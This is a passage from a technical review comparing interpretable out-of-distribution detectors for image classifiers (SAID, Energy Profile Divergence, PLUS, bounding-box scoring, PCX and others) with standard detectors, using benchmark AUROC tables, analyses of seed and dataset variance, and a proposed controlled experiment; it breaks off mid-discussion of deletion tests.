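On ViT-B/16, SAID's average AUROC was three points higher than the next-best detector's. The lowest FPR95 among the other detectors was 33.9%, from SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class. Almost nine-tenths of SAID's lead over Mahalanobis distance comes from the textures and the three greyscale sets, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. On near-OOD images, SAID tied with relative Mahalanobis distance.

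On ResNet-50, SAID and ViM performed about equally well on average, but SAID was weak on near-OOD images. Its AUROC on SSB-hard was 64.3%, compared with 72.5% when the largest logit alone was used as the score. Olson and colleagues attribute their own poor ResNet result to training the network only on ImageNet. That can't be the whole reason here, because the ViT-B/16 was trained on ImageNet too.

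Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven detectors, but not with ASH or MDS++. MDS++ computes Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1. Shin and Kim (2026) tested both in *Don't Replace, Complement*. The two papers apparently used the same trained networks, since their maximum-logit results agree to within rounding. On ResNet-50, ASH reached a near-OOD AUROC of 78.2% and a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7%, well ahead of SAID on both. On ViT-B/16, where ASH fails, MDS++ reached 79.9% and 93.3%, so SAID keeps its small far-OOD lead there.

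Karmacharya and colleagues also tested covariate shift, using digitally corrupted copies of ImageNet pictures (ImageNet-C), photographs taken under altered lighting and camera settings (ImageNet-ES), and paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R). SAID had the highest average AUROC on both backbones, though by a smaller margin on ResNet-50. Such images are usually counted as ID, so whether this is an advantage depends on the detector's purpose.

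Users might be able to infer which kind of shift caused a flag from SAID's separate layer scores. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes, corrupted images formed clusters by type of corruption at layers 4 and 7 but mostly mixed with ordinary images at the last layer. Unfamiliar objects from NINCO were easiest to detect at the last layer. A low score at an earlier layer could therefore suggest blur or noise, and a low score at the last layer could suggest a new kind of object. But the pattern has exceptions, since texture images, a semantic shift, were also easier to detect at earlier layers, and artistic renditions were easiest to detect at the last layer.

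### Sparsity or extra layers?

Unlike most standard detectors, SAID uses sparse codes and several layers, and either difference could explain its results. Adding earlier layers to the last one raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) also found, without using SAEs, that intermediate layers of large pretrained models carry rich information about distribution shift.

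To isolate the effect of sparsity, Karmacharya and colleagues gave other detectors the same extra layers, either as SAE codes or as raw activations. Relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes performed worse, but k-NN distance improved with both kinds of input, and by more than SAID did. Extra layers can therefore help a detector that uses no sparse units.

The comparison does not show that SAE codes detect better than raw activations, because it measures each method's gain over its own last-layer result, and a method that starts lower has more room to gain. Karmacharya and colleagues add that SAID still performs better than k-NN in absolute terms, but they support this with their main results, where k-NN appears to have used only the last layer, since its figures nearly match Shin and Kim's, which come from the penultimate features. They do not report AUROCs for SAID's own rule, cosine similarity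 to the class mean, on raw activations from the same four layers. If those came close to 92.4%, the SAEs would be contributing little beyond labels.

SAID has the practical advantage of storing far fewer vectors than k-NN. With 1,000 classes and four layers, it stores 4,000 mean codes, whereas k-NN on ImageNet normally stores a vector for each of more than a million training images.

Shin and Kim ran a cleaner test of sparse units, using a different detector and only the last layer. Their method, PLUS, finds the 16 SAE units that are most active on average for each class. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance using only the part of the feature vector that lies along those units' directions, and adds the result to an existing detector's score. To test whether the SAE mattered, they replaced the 16 directions with others and kept everything else the same. The table gives near-OOD AUROC averaged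 over seven backbones, with MDS++ as the existing detector.

| Source of the 16 directions | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|
| MDS++ with nothing added | 77.8 |
| Most active SAE units for the class | 79.7 |
| Directions along which the class varies most (PCA) | 79.7 |
| Most active original features for the class | 78.5 |
| Random SAE units | 77.7 |
| Random directions | 77.7 |

The SAE's directions worked better than the network's original features, but principal component analysis (PCA) matched them on average and did better on five of the seven backbones. The SAE was more consistent, never falling more than 0.9 points behind the best alternative, while PCA was 1.9 points behind in its worst case.

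PLUS raised the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tested, on all seven backbones. They don't claim that the method is interpretable, and they use the SAE only as a source of directions. PLUS also mixes the 16 units before measuring the distance, so the score has no separate term for each unit.

Unlike PCA on each class, an SAE gives all the classes a shared vocabulary. On ViT-B/16, Shin and Kim measured the overlap between two classes' sets of 16 units as the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both sets. The overlap averaged 0.21 for pairs of snake classes and 0.003 for random pairs. A person who has learned what a unit means for one snake class can often reuse that knowledge for another.

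### Energy Profile Divergence

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a vision transformer's class token, the vector that gathers information from the whole image for the classifier. The SAE has 7,680 units, of which 128 are active for each image. They averaged the SAE codes of each class's training images to get that class's "class activation profile".

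Similar classes have similar profiles. The profiles of Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies have a cosine similarity of 0.94, while those of Shih-Tzus and passenger cars have one of 0.03. OOD images tend to activate the units of whichever class they resemble. Photographs from iNaturalist that the classifier labelled "plant pot" activated the most important plant-pot units but barely activated those for rosehips. However, they activated the plant-pot units less strongly than photographs of real plant pots did, and spread their activation more evenly.

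The detector looks for that flatter shape. It takes the 15% of units with the highest means in the predicted class's profile, which is 1,152 units. It divides the class's values for these units by their sum to get proportions $Q_i$, and does the same with the new image's values to get $P_i$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the image's proportions are from the class's. With the sign turned so that higher means ID, the score is

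$$S_{\text{EPD}}(x)=-D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=-\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a class has three important units with proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) has a divergence of about 0.006, so it looks in-distribution. An image with (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has a divergence of about 0.23 because its activation is spread almost evenly across the units.

Real profiles are much longer than the codes. An image can activate at most 128 of the 1,152 units, so most $P_i$ are zero. If $A$ is the set of profile units that the image activates, and $Q_A$ is their combined share of the profile, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

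$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=-\log Q_A+\sum_{i\in A}P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i/Q_A}$$

The first part penalizes an image for missing usual units, and the second penalizes it for activating the others in unusual proportions. An image whose active units make up 60% of the profile has a divergence of at least 0.51, even if their proportions match the profile exactly. At 20%, the minimum is 1.61. A display could show the user both parts and list the most important missing units.

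Such a list would need careful reading because ID images also lack many of their class's usual units. The class profile is an average that few individual images resemble closely. With an SAE that keeps 32 units active, Shin and Kim found an average overlap of only 0.09 between the active units of two images from the same class encoded with ViT-B/16, or about five shared units out of 32.

### What the normalisation leaves out

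Dividing by the sum discards the overall strength of activation. Images with values of (6, 3, 1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have the same proportions and both get a perfect score, although Oh and colleagues' analysis shows that weak activation is typical of OOD images. The second image might have most of its activation in units that the class never uses. Energy Profile Divergence ignores those units, whereas in SAID their activation lengthens the code and lowers the score.

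Oh and colleagues compared their score, the KL divergence, with two other measures on the same profiles. The KL divergence had an average AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 85.3% for Euclidean distance, which takes strength into account, and 81.4% for cosine similarity, which ignores it. Proportions evidently matter a great deal, but the comparison does not show that strength is useless. Testing that would require adding a strength term to the divergence. Cosine similarity was the best of the measures that Karmacharya and colleagues tried for SAID, so the right measure seems to depend on the SAE and the layers.

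The next table gives all the averages. The first three rows use ImageNet as the ID data, and the last uses CIFAR-100. Swin-T is a transformer that processes an image in small windows.

| Backbone | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Average AUROC / FPR95 | Best rival, average AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 87.3 / 41.0 | MDS++, 88.7 / 39.5 |
| Swin-T | 76.8 | 92.2 | 86.0 / 43.6 | Relative Mahalanobis, 86.7 / 43.9 |
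| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 95.2 | 90.4 / 36.1 | None tested |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 / 45.4 | ViM, 88.5 / 40.2 |

Oh and colleagues emphasise that their detector had the lowest average FPR95 on ViT-B/16 in their main comparison. That comparison omits MDS++, which appears only in an appendix, without averages. MDS++'s averages are better than their detector's on both FPR95 and AUROC. In Shin and Kim's later run, MDS++ had an FPR95 of 41.2% and an AUROC of 87.9%, which puts the two detectors about level on FPR95 and MDS++ slightly ahead on AUROC.

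Two rows of the table differ from figures in the paper by Oh and colleagues. For DINOv2, they averaged the near-OOD and far-OOD results, which gives 89.2% and 40.5%, while the table averages the five datasets, as they did for the other backbones. For Swin-T, the averages in the paper's main text do not match the results for individual datasets, but the averages in the appendix do.

The detector did worse on Swin-T than on ViT-B/16. Oh and colleagues suggest that because Swin-T processes an image in windows, its summaries of the whole image are less consistent, which makes its class profiles less distinct. On CIFAR-100, ViM's rate of wrongly accepting OOD images was about five percentage points lower than the detector's.

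Energy Profile Divergence comes within about 1.5 points of the best AUROC wherever another detector is available for comparison. But it is only partly interpretable, because Oh and colleagues left the meaning of individual units to future work. The detector can show that a picture lacks unit 4,051, for example, but users cannot check this against the picture without knowing what the unit represents.

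### When the active concepts don't match the picture

SAID's labels are meant to fill this gap. Karmacharya and colleagues tested them on 200 ID images from 40 classes, 200 images with a semantic shift and 200 with a covariate shift. They took the most active units at each layer and asked GPT-5.5 whether each unit's label fitted the image. The labels fitted ID images more often than either kind of OOD image, and the difference was larger at later layers.

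GPT-5.5 had also written the labels, and it was instructed to reject a label only if the label clearly did not apply. This probably raised the agreement rates for all three groups, but it does not obviously explain the difference between them.

The concept labels are least accurate on the images that the detector is supposed to flag, which makes them less useful for understanding a flag. This is probably because the SAE learns its units from ID images and must activate $k$ of them for any input, even one that contains nothing it has a unit for.

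A chest X-ray might activate a unit labelled "white dogs". The classifier may be processing part of the X-ray as it would a white dog, in which case the label correctly describes the network's processing but not the picture. Or the label may be too narrow. The unit may respond to any pale, blurred shape, and white dogs may just be the strongest examples in ImageNet. An explanation that mentions dogs would then be wrong about both the network and the picture. The agreement test cannot distinguish these cases. Suppressing the unit, as in the blue-feather experiment, would show whether it affects the classifier's answer, and testing it on images from outside ImageNet would show what else activates it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points to the underlying difficulty that nobody has a correct list of the concepts a model uses.

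A mismatch can still help a person checking flags. If the classifier labels an X-ray "collie" and the active concepts are dogs, grass and fur, the person can see that none of them fit and confirm the flag. This works less well for near-OOD images. An unfamiliar fish could correctly activate units for fins and scales, so the user would see concepts that fit the image but don't explain the flag. Karmacharya and colleagues divided their semantic-shift images evenly among the datasets, only two of which are near-OOD, so the measured gap mostly reflects far-OOD images.

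The list would also leave out most of the score, because it would show only the three most active units at each of four layers, or 12 of the 1,024 units that contribute. Some of those 12 could also be misleading, because a strongly active unit can be one that the predicted class normally uses. Such a unit would have raised the score, yet it would appear beside the flag as if it were a reason for the flag. Ranking units by how much each one lowered the similarity would be more faithful and is easy to compute from SAID's formula.

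Neither detector uses the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so both miss some evidence about the image. ViM gains accuracy from a similar residual. The unreconstructed part may grow as images become less familiar. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* found that an SAE trained on the original CLIP became unreliable on fine-tuned versions as the images moved away from ImageNet-like data, and that its reconstructions deteriorated. The fine-tuning may account for some of this decline.

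A top-k SAE activates the same number of concepts for every input, so its count of active concepts can't help identify OOD inputs. That count may be another useful sign, since *At the Edge of Understanding* found that atypical inputs to language models activate more concepts, many of them spurious. Karmacharya and colleagues list the fixed $k$ among SAID's limitations.

In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use SAEs with less reliance on reading labels. For medical images, they learn concept vectors for each class from ID data, shift an image's internal features along these vectors, and measure how stable the classifier's prediction is. This tests whether the concepts affect the prediction, which a list of active units does not. But the vectors come only from ID images, so a disease missing from the training data has no vector of its own.

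## Does detection get worse when a detector is made interpretable?

In published comparisons, interpretable detectors typically lose little or no detection performance, but most of the differences are smaller than those that come from retraining the network or changing the test images. Results also vary by detector. Those built on sparse autoencoders roughly match the best ordinary detectors on vision transformers, while the part-based detector CODE falls well behind on ImageNet.

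### The best detectors on OpenOOD

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard with six settings, four of which use ImageNet or its 200-class subset. Two of those four are "full-spectrum" settings, where blurred or restyled pictures of known classes count as ID. Zhang and colleagues found these hard for every detector. The table lists the three best post-hoc detectors in the standard ImageNet settings and their AUROCs. The SCALE and vision transformer figures come from Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues' *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), and most of the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

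| Setting | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | SCALE 84.8, temperature scaling 83.7, GEN 83.7 | SCALE 94.0, ASH 93.9, k-NN 93.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SCALE 81.4, ASH 78.2, ReAct 77.4 | SCALE 96.5, ASH 95.7, ReAct 93.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Relative Mahalanobis 80.1, Mahalanobis 79.0, ViM 77.0 | ViM 92.8, Mahalanobis 92.6, relative Mahalanobis 92.6 |

None of these detectors has fully interpretable features. Temperature scaling and GEN, which measures how evenly the largest softmax probabilities are spread, come closest because they use named classes. Their rules are also interpretable, as is the rule for k-NN, which can show the user a neighbour to partly explain its decision. For the Mahalanobis scores and ViM, only the rules are interpretable, and only in outline, because a person can understand the idea of a distance but can't check one computed over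 hundreds of correlated features. SCALE, ASH and ReAct have short formulas, but their main steps don't correspond to anything in the image.

Detectors that are harder to interpret are not consistently more accurate. The top three on ResNet-50 are the three whose steps are hardest to interpret, but ASH is close to chance on ViT-B/16, and other detectors that are hard to follow do badly even on ResNet-50. For example, RankFeat, which removes the strongest pattern from the network's features, has a near-OOD AUROC of 51.0%. Maximum softmax probability, the simplest rule, ranks seventh on near-OOD inputs and fifteenth on far-OOD inputs among the 19 post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested with ResNet-50.

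The ranking of detectors also changes on harder test images. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on their collection of mislabeled ImageNet pictures. For every backbone, including a ResNet-50, a detector from the Mahalanobis family scored best or within 2.3 points of the best. Detectors that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group.

The *OpenOOD* leaderboard can't show whether making a detector interpretable worsens detection, because it mostly ranks ordinary scores against each other. In June 2026, *OpenOOD* supported more than twenty post-hoc detectors, but not STOOD-X, PCX, CODE or SAID. Developers have to ask for their methods to be added.

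### Counting values outside the usual range

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared a detector with a very simple rule against OpenOOD's figures. Their detector divides each class's training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity in each cluster. For a new image, it counts how many quantities fall outside a cluster's ranges, and keeps the smallest count over the clusters $K$ of the predicted class. With the sign turned so that higher means ID, the score is

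$$S_{\text{box}}(x)=-\min_{k\in K}\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[\phi_i(x)\notin[L_{k,i},U_{k,i}]\big]$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th quantity, and $L_{k,i}$ and $U_{k,i}$ are its limits in cluster $k$. Suppose an image has the values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. One cluster has the ranges 0.1–0.6, 0–0.4 and 0–0.3, so 0.7 and 0.5 fall outside. Another has the ranges 0.3–0.8, 0.1–0.5 and 0–0.4, so only 0.5 falls outside. The image scores −1.

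This rule is easy to follow, and a display could list every range that an image's values fall outside. But the quantities the rule checks are not interpretable. In a convolutional network, they include each channel's minimum and maximum, and the share of image positions where the channel is active. A user might learn that channel 212 was active in too much of the image without learning what channel 212 detects.

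Yahiaoui and colleagues tested four versions. One of them, AggBBAS-EC, is a variant of the count above. On ViT-B/16, its near-OOD AUROC was 82.3%, two points above the best score in the OpenOOD table. On ResNet-50, it scored 78.6% for near-OOD inputs and 95.1% for far-OOD inputs, lower than SCALE on both. The plain count scored about three points lower than AggBBAS-EC on ResNet-50.

### Twelve paired comparisons

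The next table compares each interpretable detector with the best ordinary score on the same data and, as far as possible, the same backbone. Where developers tested several datasets, the table uses the one with the most classes among those that include a semantic shift. Where they tested several backbones on ImageNet, it uses ViT-B/16. The best ordinary scores for that network are relative Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD inputs (80.1%) and MDS++ on far-OOD inputs (93.3%). The ordinary scores compared with CODE come from the first version of OpenOOD, as listed in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023).

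The second column lists the senses in which each detector is interpretable. Each result lists the interpretable detector's AUROC first. The last column includes tests that mix near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

| Detector | Interpretable | ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding boxes | Rule | ImageNet | 82.3 vs 80.1 (+2.2) | 92.0 vs 93.3 (−1.3) |
| STOOD-X | Rule, decision | ImageNet | 81.9 vs 80.1 (+1.8) | 92.2 vs 93.3 (−1.1) |
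| SAID | Rule, features | ImageNet | 80.0 vs 80.1 (−0.1) | 94.9 vs 93.3 (+1.6) |
| Energy Profile Divergence | Rule | ImageNet | 79.0 vs 80.1 (−1.1) | 92.8 vs 93.3 (−0.5) |
| CODE | Features, decision | ImageNet | 76.6 vs 80.8 (−4.2) | 84.4 vs 98.4 (−14.0) |
| NegLabel | Rule, features | ImageNet | – | 94.2 vs 91.5 (+2.7) |
| Counterfactual distance | Rule, decision | ImageNet-200 | – | 92.6 vs 90.2 (+2.4) |
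| PCX | Features, decision | Bird species | – | 98.0 vs 92.0 (+6.0) |
| Heatmap decoder | Decision | Tiny ImageNet | – | 85.3 vs 85.5 (−0.2) |
| FCDD | Decision | 30 ImageNet classes | – | 94 vs 97 (−3) |
| Logical rules | All three | Traffic signs | – | 99.85 vs 99.70 (+0.15) |
| Prototype network, pooling head | Decision | Scenes | – | 99.3 vs 99.5 (−0.2) |

The median difference is −0.1 points for near-OOD inputs and −0.2 for the last column. Ten of the twelve differences in the last column are no larger than three points. If making a detector interpretable usually made detection much worse, there should be large drops here, but only CODE clearly has one.

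However, the results depend on the dataset and backbone. PCX trails the best ordinary score by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, and the logical rules lose 7.4 points on primates. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the bounding boxes lose 1.3 points on near-OOD inputs and gain 5.7 on far-OOD ones.

Results are worse on ResNet-50. The bounding boxes trail SCALE by 2.8 points on near-OOD inputs and 1.4 on far-OOD inputs, and SAID trails it by 10.0 and 4.1. In its developers' test, which used different ResNet-50 weights, STOOD-X trailed the best scores by 2.9 and 8.2 points. These gaps are partly because reshaping activations works on ResNet-50 but fails on ViT-B/16, so the interpretable detectors are compared with stronger baselines. That doesn't fully explain SAID's deficit, since its own near-OOD AUROC was 8.6 points lower on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16.

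If the information-loss argument is right, interpretable features should most clearly worsen detection in near-OOD tasks. The table has only two results for this case, with SAID matching its baseline and CODE doing worse. The other near-OOD results come from detectors with interpretable rules but uninterpretable features.

The developers of the interpretable detectors produced all twelve sets of results, and they had reason to tune their own methods carefully. Some of them also chose weak baselines. PCX, for instance, was compared with only three ordinary scores. Two detectors, the heatmap decoder and FCDD, also learned from OOD images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure, the standard way of learning from such images, did best on standard benchmarks but struggled at larger scale.

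Another bias works against the interpretable detectors. Each row compares one of them with the best of several ordinary scores, and the best result is partly due to chance. If twenty detectors were equally good but their measured AUROCs varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the top one would beat a typical one by about 1.9 points on average, which is as large as most of the differences in the table.

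### Different seeds, different winners

To measure how much chance affects detection, Szyc and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Classification accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But with house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC of k-NN distance varied over a range of 50 points. Of seven detectors, k-NN was the best with one seed and the worst with another. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability varied by only 3.3 points.

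With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, k-NN still varied by 24 points and energy by 1.3. Szyc and colleagues suggest that training fixes the boundaries between classes fairly tightly but leaves much more freedom in how the features are arranged. Their network had to learn that arrangement for about 2,000 features from only 5,000 training images per class. This matters for interpretable detectors because most of them use features.

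Results are not always this unstable. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times, and the standard deviation of k-NN's AUROC was at most 0.2 points. Three runs give a less reliable estimate of variation than ten, but that can't explain a difference this large. The smaller feature vector and the different training schedule probably reduced the variation. ASH varied more than k-NN in the same three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points on far-OOD inputs.

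The performance of logit-based scores can also vary widely from one trained classifier to another. When Szyc and colleagues trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, the energy score's AUROC on images of house numbers was 29%, far below chance. It was 92% when they used geometric distortions instead. Mahalanobis distance stayed near 90% with both. Across three published versions of ResNet that classified about equally well, the AUROC of the largest-logit score ranged from 70% to 89%. Drawing a different sample of OOD images from the same dataset changed the AUROC by only about one percentage point.

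Which detector performs best also depends on the measure. Over the ten seeds, maximum softmax probability had the best average AUROC on house numbers. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it detected 26% of the house numbers, while the local outlier factor detected 38%, according to the supplement by Szyc and colleagues. Like STOOD-X, the local outlier factor compares an input's distances with those of its neighbours.

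The developers mostly used one ready-made network for the ImageNet rows in the paired table, so those rows do not show how a different seed would have changed the result.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The test images were near-OOD, far-OOD, extreme (digits and clothing) or synthetic.

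They then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The category of test image accounted for 34%. The pairing of detector and network accounted for 21%, much more than the choice of either one alone. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to 33%. A claim that one detector is better than another is therefore incomplete unless the network is specified.

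SCALE had the best average rank, at 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied a lot. Like ASH and ReAct, it did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the network developers usually test such methods on. Modern training recipes change the activation patterns that these detectors exploit. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores that use distances or feature statistics, such as k-NN. They also found that fDBD, which approximates the distance to class boundaries, was accurate and stable. An interpretable rule may therefore be an advantage when the backbone changes, although the study included no detector with interpretable features.

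Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and declined slightly above that. Accuracy can also affect which detector performs better. Averaged over the 56 networks, maximum softmax probability separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but its AUROC for misclassified ID images was only 67.7%. For k-NN, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. Overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by the shares of ID images classified correctly and incorrectly. At 76% accuracy, k-NN leads by 87.9% to 85.2%. If the same figures held for a classifier with 95% accuracy, maximum softmax probability would lead by 89.6% to 88.9%.

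The same detector on the same backbone can score very differently in different studies, as GRAM does. GRAM compares correlations between features at many layers with those seen in training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the standard ResNet-50, it had AUROCs of 61.7% on near-OOD inputs and 79.7% on far-OOD ones, near the bottom of the list. Krumpl and colleagues ranked it second, partly because their extreme and synthetic images are easy for GRAM. Even perfect scores on those two categories, averaged with Zhang and colleagues' figures, would give only 85.4%, whereas Krumpl and colleagues measured nearly 90% over all their networks and slightly more on the standard one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in implementation or settings. GRAM also beat ViM in all four categories in *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images.

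### Test images in the wrong group

Some images that researchers use as OOD test data are not OOD. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023) found that more than half of the images in some test sets for ImageNet contained an object from an ImageNet class. They built their own test set, NINCO, by checking every image for such objects. When Rozumnyi and colleagues cleaned 11 test sets, the average FPR95 of the best detectors fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The drop was 25 points on one set of species photographs and less than one point on another set, of plants.

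Errors like these can favour the wrong detector. Suppose 10% of a test set's "OOD" images show known objects in an unusual style. A detector that perfectly recognises content scores those images like any other ID images, so it ranks them as more OOD than actual ID images only half the time, and its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A detector that reacts to style could flag them all and score higher. A detector built on named objects or parts could therefore score lower because it correctly treats these images as ID.

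### Medical images

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images and found that they tend to miss unexpected objects that do not look like what the classifier has learned to examine. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

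In one test, the classifier judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and the OOD images contained ink marks or colour charts. Most detectors were better at finding reddish marks, which resemble lesions, than green, purple or black ones. The difference remained when the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, so it did not come from other differences between the photographs. In another test, they added small squares to chest X-rays. A Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily when the classifier was trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and dark squares more easily when the classifier was trained on copies with a darkened heart.

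The skin-lesion test included a rare independent evaluation of an interpretable detector, PCX. The table shows AUROC on a ResNet-18, averaged over 25 training runs.

| Detector | Charts, lesion-like colour | Charts, other colours | Ink, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | 95.2 | 94.5 | 64.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| k-NN | 91.3 | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| ViM | 65.2 | 64.0 | 74.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.5 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
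| Best of all 40 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 75.0 |

On the charts, PCX came within two points of the best of 40 detectors. On ink in other colours, it was ten points behind the best and four behind maximum softmax probability. It beat k-NN on charts but did worse than k-NN on ink, though both tests used the same networks and the same kind of photograph. Whether interpretability appears to worsen detection here depends on whether the unexpected object is a chart or a pen mark.

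Opacity doesn't explain the weakness on ink, because Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than PCX. On the real skin images, feature-based detectors lost 7.1 points on average when the colour no longer resembled a lesion, and PCX lost 5.8. Detectors based on the classifier's output lost only 1.5, but many were already close to chance on the charts, so their performance had little room to fall. Anthony and colleagues think that colour varies a lot in the training features, so scores such as Mahalanobis distance give it little weight.

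Every figure here comes from the detector's best-performing settings, which favours detectors with more settings to try. Ink and colour charts are also covariate shifts, so a hospital might want the classifier to cope with them instead of flagging them. But accuracy fell by 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black, so a flag would be useful.

### Text and tables of data

For text, the evidence covers interpretable rules but not interpretable features. Szyc and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify news as world, sports or business, and used science and technology stories as the OOD data. Over eight seeds, the simple k-NN rule had the best average AUROC at 79.2%, compared with 72.5% for energy and 71.1% for maximum softmax probability. Its simplicity did not visibly hurt detection, although its AUROC varied by 15 points across seeds and was not the highest with every seed.

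Tabular data would suit a test of interpretable features because the columns already have names. The overlap index and the tree-based detector both exceeded 97% on such data, but a user can't tell from either score which column was unusual. A fairer test would compare a detector that adds up one term per column with one that can also use combinations of columns. A patient's height and weight might each be ordinary while the combination is not, and only the second detector could flag that. The difference between the two detectors' results would measure how much detection performance is lost in exchange for the simpler explanation.

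### An experiment that could settle it

The comparisons so far are between finished detectors that differ in many ways besides interpretability. Shin and Kim came closer to a controlled test when they swapped the 16 directions in their detector and kept everything else the same. A decisive experiment would extend this by limiting interpretability in steps.

The researchers would start with a fixed set of trained networks, such as Krumpl and colleagues' 56, plus some transformers and medical classifiers. For each network, they would collect candidate features, including its original features and the units of an SAE. People would then see a feature's label and a new image, and predict whether the feature is active. A feature would count as interpretable if they were right often enough. The images should include OOD ones, since SAID's labels fitted those least well.

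The detector could then use only $k$ features, with $k$ rising from 3 to several hundred. For each $k$, the researchers would build one version from interpretable features and another from any features in the pool, using the same scoring rule and the same method of selection. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the total cost of the limit divides into two parts:

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{named}}(k)=\big[A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{any}}(k)\big]+\big[A_{\text{any}}(k)-A_{\text{named}}(k)\big]$$

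The first part is the loss from using fewer features, and the second is the loss from requiring those features to have names. If the unrestricted detector reaches 84%, the best ten features reach 82%, and the best ten named features reach 79%, the total loss is five points, two from using fewer features and three from requiring names. Either part could be negative, because removing noisy features can improve detection.

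A second series would keep the features fixed and vary the rule, from a sum of separate terms, to a distance that accounts for correlations, to a small neural network. This would separate the detection performance lost by using an interpretable rule from that lost by using interpretable features, which the paired table cannot do.

Each version would need to be tuned over the same number of trial settings, using validation images whose classes do not appear in the test, as in Zhang and colleagues' protocol. Someone who had developed none of the methods should run the test. The test sets should contain no ID objects, separate near-OOD from far-OOD inputs, and include unexpected objects in several colours. If one version used CLIP to supply new named features, the unrestricted detector would need access to CLIP too.

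The result would be a graph of AUROC against $k$, with one curve for detectors limited to named features and one for detectors that can use any features. If accuracy depends on opacity, the named-feature curve should stay below the other even when $k$ is large, especially for near-OOD inputs. If engineers can build accurate detectors from inspectable parts, the curves should meet while $k$ is small enough for a person to read all the features. The graph would not test the view that engineers should build an accurate detector first and explain it afterwards, because such explanations don't change its scores.

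The number of networks needed depends on how much the difference between two detectors varies from one network to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about $7.8\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ networks, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference. If $\sigma$ is 3 points, it needs 18 networks to detect a two-point difference and 71 to detect a one-point difference. Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.1 points. Post-hoc detectors don't require retraining the backbones, so most of the cost would be paying people to check the names.

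## Are the explanations faithful, and do they help people?

Making a detector interpretable without reducing its accuracy has little benefit if its explanations are wrong or unusable. Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly describes the detector's calculation, needs a separate test from usefulness, because users can be confused by a correct explanation or convinced by a wrong one. Researchers have mostly run these tests on ordinary classifiers, so much of the evidence about OOD detectors is indirect.

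### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the parts of an input that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how far the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input, restores the most important parts first, and measures how quickly the output recovers. Chong and colleagues tested heatmaps with a deletion test.

The result depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested explanations of a classifier that recognises cyberattacks on drones. They replaced the top $k$ features, $S_k$, with values drawn from the training data and measured the average drop in the probability of the original class $y$:

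$$\Delta_k=p_y(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[p_y(x_{S_k\leftarrow\tilde x_{S_k}})\big]$$

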